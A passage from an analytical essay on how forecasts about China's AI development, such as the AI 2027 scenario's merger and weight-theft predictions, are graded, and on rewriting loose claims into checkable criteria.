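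When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario, they hoped it would "rhyme with reality". Beijing's export controls and its growing stake in DeepSeek might meet that standard, since both increase the state's role. But the scenario describes a merger, and neither of these is one. Much of a scenario forecast's persuasive power comes from its specific details, so it seems fair to grade those as well as the general direction.

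Secrecy also makes market prices easy to misread. Most markets resolve No if there is no public evidence by the deadline, so their prices reflect the chance that an event will both happen and become known in time. If a theft has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of becoming public by the deadline, traders should price it at 6%. A reader who takes the 6% as the chance of theft will greatly underestimate the risk. A scorecard has the same weakness if it automatically treats a lack of evidence as proof that an event didn't happen.

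Some criteria also leave out the case that worries people. The State of AI Report has a new forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model by its 2027 edition. This is more precise than most forecasts of theft, but it wouldn't cover an employee who took the weights for Chinese intelligence or a hack run mainly by people. It would cover an attack by criminals with no link to China.

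The AI Futures Project had an interest in grading its own forecast generously, but it gave itself a lower score than the outsider who had checked the scenario in October 2025, and it was open about the missing merger. Its grading of China suffers more from a lack of expertise than a lack of honesty. The team kept the 12% estimate of China's compute share without a strong basis for it, and left the hardest number, DeepCent's compute, out of the score. An independent judge who reads Chinese company records would probably have found more to grade.

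Outside graders have their own motives. Haus writes that he wants to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, and the person who made the June scorecard for *Situational Awareness* wants people to visit the website. Both disclose this and publish their reasons. The scorecard's author also warns that concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to grade, which biases any scorecard against strategic claims that may matter more. This has happened with claims about China. Graders have checked coding scores to a decimal place but have written only a paragraph about the General Secretary's change of mind.

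A forecaster's general record is not much help here. The State of AI Report was 57% accurate over 69 forecasts, counting partial successes as half. A July 2026 review found 38% accuracy on geopolitics, but it covered only four forecasts, and a successful fifth would have raised the figure to 50%.

### How to make the claims checkable

Some forecasters already use methods that would help. The June scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. For example, a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations in a row would reopen its verdict on open models. The State of AI Report never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for each grade. The rules for the market on the leadership's view of AGI list the kinds of sources that count and instruct the judge to lean towards No in doubtful cases.

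The forecasting group Sentinel made the vague idea of catching up testable by defining a model at the level of Claude Fable as one that scores at least 160 on Epoch AI's index. It gave a 73% chance that China would have such a model by March 2027. In April, the group's average forecast for an open model at the level of Mythos had been mid-December 2026, and a reader asked whether the new forecast used a lower threshold or the forecasters had changed their minds. If both forecasts had given a score from the start, the reader could have compared them directly.

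The main assumptions about China could be rewritten in a similar way:

| Loose claim | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| China nationalises AI research | By the end of 2027, state bodies control more than half of the votes in at least three of the ten leading developers, or a published order puts three of them under one management |
| China pools its chips | By the end of 2027, Epoch AI estimates that a single project uses at least a quarter of the AI compute inside China |
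| Chinese models are six months behind | In CAISI's first assessment of a Chinese model in 2027, the model matches an American one released four to eight months earlier |
| China steals an American model | By the end of 2030, the developer or a government publicly blames the Chinese state for stealing a named model's weights |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. A quarter of China's compute is well above DeepSeek's current share and well below the collective's half in the story, so reaching it would show a large change without having to match the story's figure. Voting rights are a better test of control than share ownership because shares can be non-voting, as most of the state's stake in DeepSeek is. The lag question names the tester in advance so that nobody can choose whichever ranking suits their view afterwards.

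These versions would still miss a classified team working with a copy of one company's model. For secret events, a grader could add an "unconfirmed" result and check again after several years. The forecaster should then give two probabilities, one that the event happens and one that the public learns of it by the deadline. A forecaster who expects a merger to come late should also publish the latest acceptable date at the start. For the merger in *AI 2027*, that date would be the end of May or the beginning of June 2027 at a pace of 58%, the slowest in the team's headline range from February.
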